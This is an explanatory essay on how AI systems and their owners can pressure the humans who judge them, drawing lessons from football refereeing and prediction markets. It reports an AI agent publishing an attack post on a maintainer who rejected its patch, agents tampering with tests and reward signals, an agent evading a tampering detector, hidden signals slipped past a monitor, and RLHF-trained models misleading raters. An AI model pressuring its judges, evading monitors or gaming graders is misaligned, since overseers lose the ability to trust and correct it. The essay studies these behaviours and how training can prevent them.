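# How AI Systems and Their Owners Can Pressure the People Who Judge Them, and What Sport Shows About Defenses

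## Human verdicts as the measure of success

Many activities have no instrument that measures success, so a person decides. Referees rule on fouls, examiners mark essays and editors accept or reject articles. Companies also train artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots on the ratings that people give their answers, and people review much of the work that AI systems produce. Anyone who gains from a favourable decision can try to earn it. They can also try to influence the person who makes it with lies, money or threats, or try to get someone more friendly into the job.

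Three cases from 2026 illustrate how much can depend on one person's judgment. On 11 July, Argentina and Switzerland were tied 1–1 in a World Cup quarterfinal when the referee, João Pinheiro, booked Argentina's Leandro Paredes for a foul on Breel Embolo. After the video officials had him review the replay, Pinheiro decided that Embolo had faked the foul and sent Embolo off with a second yellow card. Argentina won 3–1 after extra time. Robson (2026), in *What to know about new rules and technology*, called the decision a pivotal point in the match.

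*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the code review, a much smaller case. In February, an AI system with its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, asked to add a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request, and the system published a blog post attacking him.

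Gamblers staked more than 14 million dollars on whether Iran would strike Israel on 10 March, under rules that excluded any missile Israel intercepted. Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for The Times of Israel, wrote that a missile hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes the death threats he got from people who needed him to write that only debris had landed.

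An *adjudicator*, or judge, is a person whose *verdict* (a decision, score or report) determines whether an outcome counts as success. Pinheiro, Shambaugh and Fabian were all judges in this sense, though Fabian had never agreed to be one. An *optimizer* is a person, organization or AI system that searches for actions that raise a measured result. A *deployer* is the person or organization that runs an AI system and gains from its success. *Pressure* is any attempt to change a verdict by acting on the judge rather than on the thing being judged.

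A verdict can be wrong without any pressure. Under *Law 5 The Referee* (2026), published by the International Football Association Board (IFAB), video officials only assist; the referee makes the final decision, and the result stands. Sixteen days after the Swiss player Embolo was sent off in the World Cup quarterfinal against Argentina, IFAB's *Circular no. 34* (2026) told referees that video review of a first yellow card may correct which player committed the offence, but may not change the offence itself. Associated Press' *Rules panel says sending Swiss player off in World Cup quarterfinals* (2026) took this to confirm that Embolo should have stayed on the field. According to beIN Sports' *FIFA defends VAR decisions at the 2026 World Cup* (2026), FIFA, which runs the tournament, denied any error and held that the decision had "restored justice". FIFA has some basis for its position, because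 the circular covers competitions that start on or after 1 July 2026, when the World Cup was already under way. Egypt, which Argentina had beaten in the previous round, complained that referees favoured Argentina. But the Embolo dispute is about how to interpret a rule, and a wrong interpretation is weak evidence that someone pressured the referee.

### Where people judge AI

People probably give more verdicts on AI during training than at any other stage. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RLHF as a replacement for hand-written reward rules. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one.

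So the developer starts by collecting such picks. Raters see a question with two answers, A and B, and choose. The developer then trains a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human ratings and takes the raters' place for the rest of training. It gives each answer a number, r, and the usual formula (named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry) turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

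P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that scored well. The algorithm maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The penalty is needed because a reward model scores text unreliably when it is unlike anything the raters saw. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they still train it to fit the raters' choices.

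This procedure does not require the chatbot to know that raters exist. The training algorithm does the searching, and it strengthens any behaviour that scored well, whether for good reasons or bad ones.

An *AI agent* is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. It receives a goal, takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. A chatbot in training can reach the person rating it only through its answers, but an agent with a browser can look up who is judging it and where they work, then write to them and their employer.

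Code review is one place where humans already judge the work of AI agents. In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose a change through a pull request, a process Mossdorf briefly explains for outsiders in *AI Agent Publicly Attacks Developer After Code Change Rejected*. A *maintainer* decides which changes enter the project. Automated tests can catch a change that breaks something, but the maintainer has to judge whether the change is worth having and who will look after it in five years.

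In an outside evaluation, an independent group judges a model as a whole. The developer gives the group access, the group tests what the model can do and how it behaves, and its report may affect whether the developer releases the model or whether customers trust it. The tests produce numbers, but the evaluator chooses which tests to use, and that choice can determine much of a model's ranking. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight ways of measuring how persuasive AI models are. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three of the reliable tests of manipulation. A developer with a stake in the ranking therefore has a reason to care which tests the evaluator chooses.

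A prediction market sells tokens on future events. If the event happens, each "yes" token pays one dollar and each "no" token becomes worthless, so someone has to establish whether it happened. The *resolution source* is the report or vote that settles the bet. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, specifies in each bet's rules where the answer should come from, such as an official announcement or a particular website. Anyone may then propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically 750 dollars, which they lose if they are wrong. If nobody objects within two hours, the outcome stands. An objector must post an equal bond, which starts a second round. If someone objects again, there is a debate of 24 to 48 hours, and then holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the question. Because these voters need a source of facts, a reporter can greatly influence the result without having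 a vote.

### What pressure is not

The simplest alternative to pressuring a judge is to do better work. For example, a maintainer might reject an agent's patch because it slows down old computers, then accept the agent's rewrite because it fixes the problem.

Exploiting a badly written rule is less innocent, but it doesn't act on the judge either. In football, a goalkeeper may not handle a ball that a team-mate deliberately kicks to them, but may handle one that a team-mate heads. A defender could therefore flick the ball up and head it back, which satisfies the wording of the ban but defeats its purpose. The referee sees what happened, so the remedy is to fix the rule, and IFAB's *Law 12 Fouls and Misconduct* (2026) makes the trick an offence. A bettor on a prediction market who reads the small print about intercepted missiles while everybody else reads the headline is also just exploiting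 the wording. Law 12 separately covers players who try to deceive the referee by feigning injury or pretending to have been fouled. Rewriting the foul rule wouldn't help there, because the rule is fine and the referee has a false belief about what happened.

An AI system can also tamper with an automated grader. Developers often score coding agents with software that runs a set of tests, and an agent can edit the test file so that every test passes. Fixing this is a computer security problem. Polymarket also settles some of its bets on cryptocurrency prices automatically, by comparing two figures from a fixed data feed. A trader might try to move the price but can't threaten a voter, because no one votes on the result.

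These categories overlap. If a manager reads the faked test results and approves the code, the agent has also deceived a judge. Reward models are hard to classify for a different reason, which is that they are software that imitates people. An answer full of odd phrases that happen to score well exploits the software if any human rater would reject it. But if an answer scores well because it would fool human raters, it counts as deception, even if no rater ever reads it.

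### Where persuasion ends

The definition of pressure cannot cover everything that changes a judge's mind, because judges need to hear arguments. A maintainer who ignored every contributor would reject good code, and Polymarket sets aside time for evidence before a vote.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines *rational persuasion* as persuasion that has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around the listener's capacity to reason or weakens it, and deception is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. These definitions give a workable test for arguments made to judges. An argument is honest if it concerns the thing judged and the judge is free to check it. "The replay shows contact with the ankle" passes this test, while "Remember who decides on your next appointment" fails even if it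 is true, because it concerns the judge's career instead of the play.

The test will not settle every case. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one problem with a popular account that treats it as hidden influence. The account fits gaslighting and misdirection but not nagging and guilt trips, which people also call manipulation even though they are hard to miss. A maintainer who gets forty polite messages about one patch has not been lied to or threatened, but may still give in from exhaustion. A bettor who sends a reporter accurate footage without mentioning the bet seems to deserve milder criticism, since the reporter can check the footage no matter who sent it.

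*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four marks of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent is the hardest to establish in an AI system because its habits come from training. It therefore seems more practical to read "attempt" broadly enough to include any behaviour that training or planning selected because it influenced the judge. A low score on a manipulation test also doesn't mean that a model lacks the skill, since some of the more capable models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* declined to manipulate. One test asked models to argue for a false claim. Counting only the attempts in which they did so produced a ranking that followed general capability and agreed with the tests of honest persuasion.

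In football, IFAB's *‘Only the captain’ guidelines* allow one player from each team, usually the captain, to approach the referee after a major decision, and that player must do so respectfully. Others who crowd round risk a yellow card, even if they are making the same point as the captain. IFAB objects to crowding because it can intimidate the referee.

A harder case at the same World Cup involved the American striker Folarin Balogun, who received a red card, which carries an automatic one-match ban. President Donald Trump telephoned FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, to ask for a review, according to an anonymous source in *FIFA lifts U.S. player Balogun's red card suspension at World Cup* (Blum and Price, 2026). FIFA then put the ban on hold for a year's probation, which left Balogun free to play. *FIFA under fire for World Cup red card retraction* (DW, 2026) reported condemnation from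 coaches, referees, fans and UEFA, the European football body. FIFA's rules do allow such a deferral, and it had deferred bans for Cristiano Ronaldo and two other players in the preceding months. Whether the call changed the outcome is unknown. Asking for a review is ordinary enough, but this request looks like pressure because it came from the head of state of a host country, who could do a good deal to help or harm FIFA and didn't need to say so on the telephone.

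### Four routes, and who takes them

An optimizer can *deceive the judge*. Examples are Embolo's fall, if Pinheiro read the replay correctly, and a chatbot answer that hides a mistake in confident prose. An optimizer can also *reward or threaten the judge* without changing what the judge believes. A referee who takes a bribe to call a foul knows there was none, so better replays would protect against deception but not bribery.

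Judges on a panel can *trade votes*. One judge favours another's candidate today, and the other returns the favour in a different contest. No money has to change hands, and each score may look defensible by itself. This route requires more than one judge, so it doesn't apply to a lone maintainer. The last route is to *control who judges and on what terms*, which happens before there is any verdict. If a company chooses its own evaluator, sets the fee, and decides which version of the model the evaluator sees and for how many days, it may get a mild report even from someone completely honest.

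Either the AI system or its deployer can take these routes. An agent told only to get a patch accepted might try to embarrass the maintainer. A company executive might pressure an evaluator over lunch, with no AI involved. A developer can retrain the agent or take away its email account, but restraining the executive takes contracts and law. In an intermediate case, a deployer gives an agent a vague goal and does not monitor what it does. A judge who sees only a hostile message often cannot tell which of these cases produced it. Football referees face a similar problem when someone on the team bench commits an offence and they cannot identify the offender, so they show the card to the senior coach present.

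### Why sport is a useful comparison

Evidence about pressure on people who judge AI is recent and patchy. There is much more evidence about pressure on judges in sport. Referees and judging panels give the same kinds of verdicts thousands of times a year, so researchers can look for patterns that no single decision would reveal. The stakes are high enough for people to cheat. The records are unusually open. For the Argentina–Switzerland match alone, FIFA (2026) published a data report with line-ups, substitutions and play in each part of the field. Referees must also file a report on every match.

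The evidence from sport has limits. It covers only the corruption that somebody discovered, and successful bribery tends to go unrecorded. A referee also decides in seconds in front of a crowd, whereas someone rating chatbot answers works alone, on text that may be too technical to check. And an athlete cannot try ten thousand variants of a dive overnight to see which one works, as an AI system might. Sport is therefore a better guide to how human judges respond to money, fear and rules than to what tactics an AI system might find.

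In July 2024, IFAB published guidelines on letting only captains approach the referee, alongside a trial. *Only the captain can approach the referee* (IFAB, 2025) records that the board ended the trial on 1 March 2025 and let competitions adopt a combined version of the two from July 2025. That version becomes compulsory for competitions starting on or after 1 July 2027. Until then, some competitions will have the rule and others will not, so researchers can compare how players treat referees in the two groups.

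## Why optimizing for a verdict gives a reason to influence the judge

Suppose a developer scores a coding agent by the share of its patches that a maintainer accepts. The agent can raise its score by writing better patches or by making the maintainer more inclined to accept them regardless of quality. Because the score depends only on the verdict, a patch accepted for a bad reason counts as much as any other accepted patch.

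The chance of approval depends on the quality of the work, Q, and on the state of the judge, J. That state covers anything about the judge that bears on the verdict, such as beliefs, tiredness, fear or hope of a better job. An action can change both. To a first approximation, the gain from an action is a sum:

gain in approval = (change in Q × effect of Q on approval) + (change in J × effect of J on approval)

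An optimizer that maximizes approval responds only to the total amount of approval, whatever its source. When a point of approval takes less effort to gain by influencing the judge than by improving the work, the best strategy is to influence the judge. That seems likely to happen sooner or later, because the easy improvements to the work run out.

The J term is zero only if the action cannot affect the judge, or if the judge's state makes no difference to the verdict. Human judges rarely meet either condition. A maintainer has to read the patch, and reading it changes what the maintainer believes. Honest explanation also works through J, so nobody would want to remove the term altogether. But the score is the same whether the maintainer approves the patch because they understand it or because they are afraid to reject it.

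### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of a decision and its possible effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantity it maximizes, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. The coding agent's diagram has two paths:

action → quality of the patch → approval

action → state of the maintainer → approval

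In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proved a simple test for whether such a graph allows a *control incentive*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it gains by using its decision to change that thing. In the formal definition, one variable is given the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else about the decision stays the same. The agent has a control incentive over that variable if, under every optimal policy, some such swap would change the expected payoff. A graph allows this exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the payoff. The maintainer's headache fails the test because the agent's decision does not affect it, even though the headache affects the verdict. A log file that nobody reads also fails, because it does not affect the verdict.

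A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the arrows don't show how large an effect is, and it may be too small to matter. For this reason, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams only to rule out incentives.

In one example from Carey and colleagues, a social media company trains an algorithm to choose posts that attract clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. If emotional users are easier to predict, the algorithm can score better by making users more emotional. The user is a judge here, and each click is a verdict. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues still described this as a hypothesis about real social media, so the example shows a possible incentive and is not evidence that any company's feed works this way.

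The proposed fix is to reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Posts would still change opinions, but the algorithm would gain nothing from the change. The prediction model must leave out the effect of changed opinions, for instance by learning from users who each saw only one post. Even then, the fix can fail if another variable acts as a proxy for opinions. For example, an algorithm that gains from keeping people online late at night might shift their opinions just as much, even with no incentive to change them.

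In RLHF, people's feedback determines the reward rule. *Feedback tampering* means raising one's measured reward by influencing the people who give the feedback, or how their feedback updates the rule. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the rule so that each diamond in the goal area adds one point per step and each rock subtracts one. The grid also has two tiles that flip the value of rocks and diamonds when the agent steps on them.

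An agent that maximizes its observed reward sets both values to plus one, stays away from the user and collects everything. Avoiding the one person who would have marked it down is enough, so it never lies to the user or threatens them. Similarly, a contributor might send patches only when the strict maintainer is on holiday.

One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans by its current reward rule, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the rule it will have later. But if the agent takes into account that a corrected rule would change its later behaviour, it protects the mistaken rule by avoiding the user, and gathers rocks. If it ignores this when planning, it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

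Another remedy is to have the agent treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants. The agent then goes to the user as soon as possible, as the designer hoped. But it also has a reason to get more information by unpleasant means, such as forceful interrogation, and it may ignore a valid correction if the designer misjudged how feedback relates to the user's wishes.

### Judges whose standards change

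These remedies assume that what the user wants is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person whose way of scoring outcomes changes over time, partly because of the AI system's actions.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially rates exposure to them at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over any run longer than two steps, converting him therefore gives the highest total. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him, even though he objected at the start.

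Scoring everything by Bob's original views protects him, but only because those views were sensible. If he had started as a believer, the same rule would have kept him one. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found flaws in all of them. Some reward influence that people would not want, and others are so cautious that in many settings they rule out doing anything.

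You also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence was bad. The payoffs could be identical if the conspiracy theories were replaced with a statistics course that a student hates in the first week and values for the rest of their life. A maintainer who comes to accept an agent's coding style may have learned something or may have been too tired to keep arguing. To tell which, someone has to find out how the change happened. A developer who keeps collecting ratings from the same users has a mild form of this problem, because the model has already helped shape those users.

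### When influence pays

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the points each option uses up. Approval is worth 100 points to the optimizer, and the current work has a 0.5 chance of getting it. Honest effort raises the chance to 0.7 and uses up 10 points. Influencing the judge raises it to 0.9 and uses up 15.

| Choice | Chance of approval | Cost | Expected gain after cost |
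|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the work as it is | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Honest effort | 0.7 | 10 | 60 |
| Influence the judge | 0.9 | 15 | 75 |

Influence wins by 15 points. If V is the value of approval, h the cost of honest effort and i the cost of influence, influence beats honest effort when

0.9V − i > 0.7V − h, or i − h < 0.2V

If a favorable verdict is worth 100 points, influencing the judge is the better option as long as its drawbacks exceed those of honest work by less than 20 points. If the verdict is worth 1,000 points, that limit rises to 200. Higher stakes therefore make influence more attractive unless its drawbacks grow too. The actual drawbacks of a bribe or threat depend on the judge and the setting.

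Influencing the judge can also leave an optimizer with no reason to improve the patch. Once influence has raised the chance of approval to 0.9, honest effort can add at most 0.1. That gain is worth 10 points, the same number deducted for the effort.

Now suppose that someone detects the influence with probability d. The optimizer then loses the approval and pays a penalty, F. Its expected gain is 90(1 − d) − dF − 15, which exceeds the 60 points from honest effort only when

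d < 15 / (90 + F)

With no penalty beyond the lost approval, a detection rate above about 17% makes honesty the better choice. A penalty of 60 points lowers that threshold to 10%, and a penalty of 210 points lowers it to 5%. Hard tasks need closer checking. If honest effort cost 25 points, submitting the work as it is for 50 points would be better than making the effort. Without a penalty, the detection rate would then have to exceed 28% to make submitting it as it is better than influencing the judge.

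Large penalties don't remove the need for good detection, because they rely on accurate accusations. Suppose a checker flags 10% of the optimizers that influence the judge and 10% of those that work honestly. The penalty falls equally on both groups, so influence stays 13 points ahead however large the penalty is.

The formula also treats d as fixed, but an optimizer can look for methods that the checker misses. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can raise its reward by shoving a block. The researchers trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for detection. That agent learned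 to alternate between the blocks and move each one a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Overall, it tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for an agent trained without the detector. The detector clearly failed to deter tampering, though the increase means little because results for the ordinary agents varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs.

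Penalties also need to reach whoever is optimizing. A fine affects a company's accounts, but it affects a model's behaviour only if the developer builds it into training or the model takes it into account when planning.

### Influence without intent

All of this assumes an optimizer that pursues approval, and a trained model may not be one. The training algorithm uses the reward, but the model need not represent it or try to increase it. Training might instead give the model a habit of writing clear code, just as a child praised for honesty can become an adult who is honest when nobody is watching. If so, a diagram of what would raise the model's reward is a poor guide to its behavior. Carey and colleagues do assume an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

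The objection is right about motives, but influence does not require a motive. In the basic training method that Uesato and colleagues build on, each update makes an action more likely in proportion to the approval it received. They therefore analyse *update incentives*, the direction in which each training step pushes behaviour, regardless of what the model wants, if it wants anything.

Suppose a chatbot flatters its raters by accident in 1% of its answers, and flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.9 while plain ones earn 0.7. RLHF penalizes moving away from the original chatbot, and β is the strength of that penalty. With the usual form of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each behaviour's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Flattery then rises to about 36% of answers at β = 0.05 and to more than 99% at β = 0.02. Experiments have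 found that training on human approval can teach models to mislead the people who rate them.

The objection still has some force, though, because training can strengthen only what a model already does now and then. A chatbot will flatter someone by chance, but it is much less likely to look up a reviewer's employer by chance, write to the employer and wait three days for the result. So the objection is stronger for elaborate schemes than for flattery or false confidence. It is weaker when an agent plans as it works. An agent told to get a patch accepted can work out that the maintainer is the obstacle, even if training never rewarded it for pressuring anyone.

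*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path in the diagram runs from its decision through that outcome to its payoff. Cutting the path removes intent in this sense, but the agent may still influence the outcome as a side effect. For example, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated users who grow more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted those users' tastes.

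### Removing the incentive in training

Several training methods are meant to keep an AI system from gaining reward by influencing the judge. They apply to the AI system, so they don't stop a deployer from pressuring a judge in person.

A system rewarded for correct predictions has an incentive to influence events. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, for example, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses an early remedy called a counterfactual oracle, which tosses a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets zero reward whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later sets the reward by comparing the answer with the facts. The answer can therefore influence events only when the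 system gains nothing by it. This suits stock prices, which anyone can look up a week later, but not code review, because a maintainer has to read a patch before giving a verdict.

#### Decoupled approval

*Decoupled approval* is designed for cases where someone does have to give a rating. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training uses only that rating, which cuts the link between what the agent does and how that action is rated.

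Suppose an agent can tamper with the rating system, which adds 10 points to the next rating. In ordinary training, that rating is for the tampering, so tampering gets the 10 points. With decoupling, the points go to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. Over many rounds, every action gets the same average bonus, and the bonus cancels out because training compares actions and cannot make all of them more likely at once.

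In the apple-collecting world, Uesato and colleagues found tampering in 78% of episodes under standard training, which maximized long-run reward. Tampering fell to 18% when the agent instead maximized a supervisor's approval of each single action, and decoupling reduced it to 6%. An agent whose true rewards were out of its reach also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent's remaining tampering was probably mostly accidental. The decoupled agent also did the intended task well, averaging a score of 13.7 against the standard agent's 1.0. In a second version of the method, built on a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

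Most of the improvement came from rewarding single actions rather than from decoupling. The agent without decoupling tampered only when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. The experiment also used a simulated supervisor with accurate opinions. A human would find it harder to rate actions that never take place.

The mathematical guarantee requires tampering to raise all ratings by the same amount. A threat that frightens a rater into approving everything roughly fits that condition. Persuasion usually does not, because a misleading argument for one patch raises the rating of that patch in particular. The supervisor has to read a proposal to rate it, and the proposal can mislead the supervisor even if the agent never carries it out.

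#### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues first define parts of the world as *delicate* if they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to write down what state they should be in. They give a person's political beliefs as an example, and a judge's state of mind would also qualify. A *path-specific objective* gives an action the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action. The action can still affect the judge, but training gives it no credit for approval gained that way. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from the action to the judge.

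In a simple test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short way, because the method removes only the reason to push.

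The researchers also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Across 100 runs, three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. None stopped the drift, because these users came to like whatever they saw. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that ordinary, unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to harm it, and stability is hard to prove.

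Applying this to a human judge would be difficult because the developer has to estimate what the judge would have thought after a different action. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure that without further assumptions. The developer could calculate it in a simulation, but a maintainer's beliefs are much harder to simulate than a person on a path. Someone also has to decide which beliefs count as delicate. If all of them do, the agent gets no credit for explaining its patch well, but if beliefs about the patch are exempt, the agent can still gain by making the maintainer believe false things about it.

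#### MONA

An agent may also prepare the ground over many steps. It could spend months sending a maintainer small, helpful fixes and then submit a bad patch to someone who has stopped checking carefully. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this, because it gives early actions credit for the rewards that follow:

credit for a step = reward now + all later rewards, usually with less weight on distant ones

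*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

credit for a step = reward now + the overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves that this removes the agent's incentive to control any later state or reward. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. The months of friendly fixes earn only the approval the overseer gives them at the time, and nothing extra when the bad patch gets through.

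The researchers tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests, which raised its measured score, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured score and wrote better code.

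In the second setting, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them using only its own summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and they had a monitor penalize any mention of it. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary became more negative, and the monitor did not detect this signal even though it read the full text. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality. In the third setting, a grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera with one box so that it could score twice, and MONA again prevented this.

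The protection depends on where the overseer's opinion comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the result of a trial run by a frozen copy of the model instead of on the forecast, and the hidden signals came back. So an overseer who waits for results loses much of the protection, even though people usually consider waiting for results good practice.

MONA also has a drawback, since an agent trained with it cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that experts first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first. They also warned that training against a weak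 monitor can produce behaviour the monitor misses, much as weak antibiotics breed resistant bacteria.

MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but by the same theorem it leaves the incentive to influence the current approval. Within a single step, an answer that flatters the overseer or hides a mistake can still win approval. A developer can shorten the steps until each one is easy to check, but even one message can mislead. MONA also removes only the encouragement to manipulate that comes from this stage of training, so a model that has already learned to manipulate people may continue to do so.

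## How models trained on human approval mislead their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF can make a model better at winning approval without making it better at its work. People judged the model's answers from before and after RLHF on two tasks with answer keys, so the researchers could tell when the judges were wrong.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

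During RLHF, though, the reward came from imitations of human judgment. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one human and another. The correlation between true correctness and human verdicts was only 0.49.

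The human judges were 35 freelancers and ten students with Python experience. The freelancers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups practised first, and the researchers dropped people who were careless or who simply agreed with the model. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew which version of the model had written an answer.

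RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often. In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that are mistaken, and the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
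| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Of every 100 wrong programs, the students accepted about 30 before RLHF and 48 after it. The researchers calculated this false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase isn't due to the trained model failing on trickier questions. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

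The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. The original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model produced convincing statistics and kept to one line of argument. In programming, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all of the evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and the evaluator immediately saw that it was wrong.

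The time limit must have mattered. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes around 15 minutes, five times as long as the evaluators had, and they made mistakes on more than 40% of questions even before the model was trained with RLHF. The people who produced the answer key had no time limit. But Wen and colleagues never varied the limit, so we can't tell from their experiment how many of the errors an extra ten minutes would have prevented.

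### What training on correctness changed

To find the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged a random 160 of the original 250 questions. This time correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imitation rewards. In the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing because the training didn't reward explanations, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators' confidence better predicted whether they were right.

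The training method was the same, so reinforcement learning doesn't make a model misleading by itself. The problem came from rewarding answers for looking right. The comparison doesn't show why that reward was faulty. A reward model might favour bad arguments because human raters find them convincing, or because it lacks information that a human rater would have. Developers can't easily avoid the problem by using an answer key instead, because they rely on human ratings mainly where none exists.

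Missing information was a serious problem in the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that neither reward model received the passage, and that the model in training received only its first few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged these fragments too short to settle the answer in 86–88% of cases. With so little of the text, a model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

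Chandna and colleagues then corrected the version with the general reward model. They supplied the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, the model learned little. Even so, its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, which suggests that the original result was fragile.

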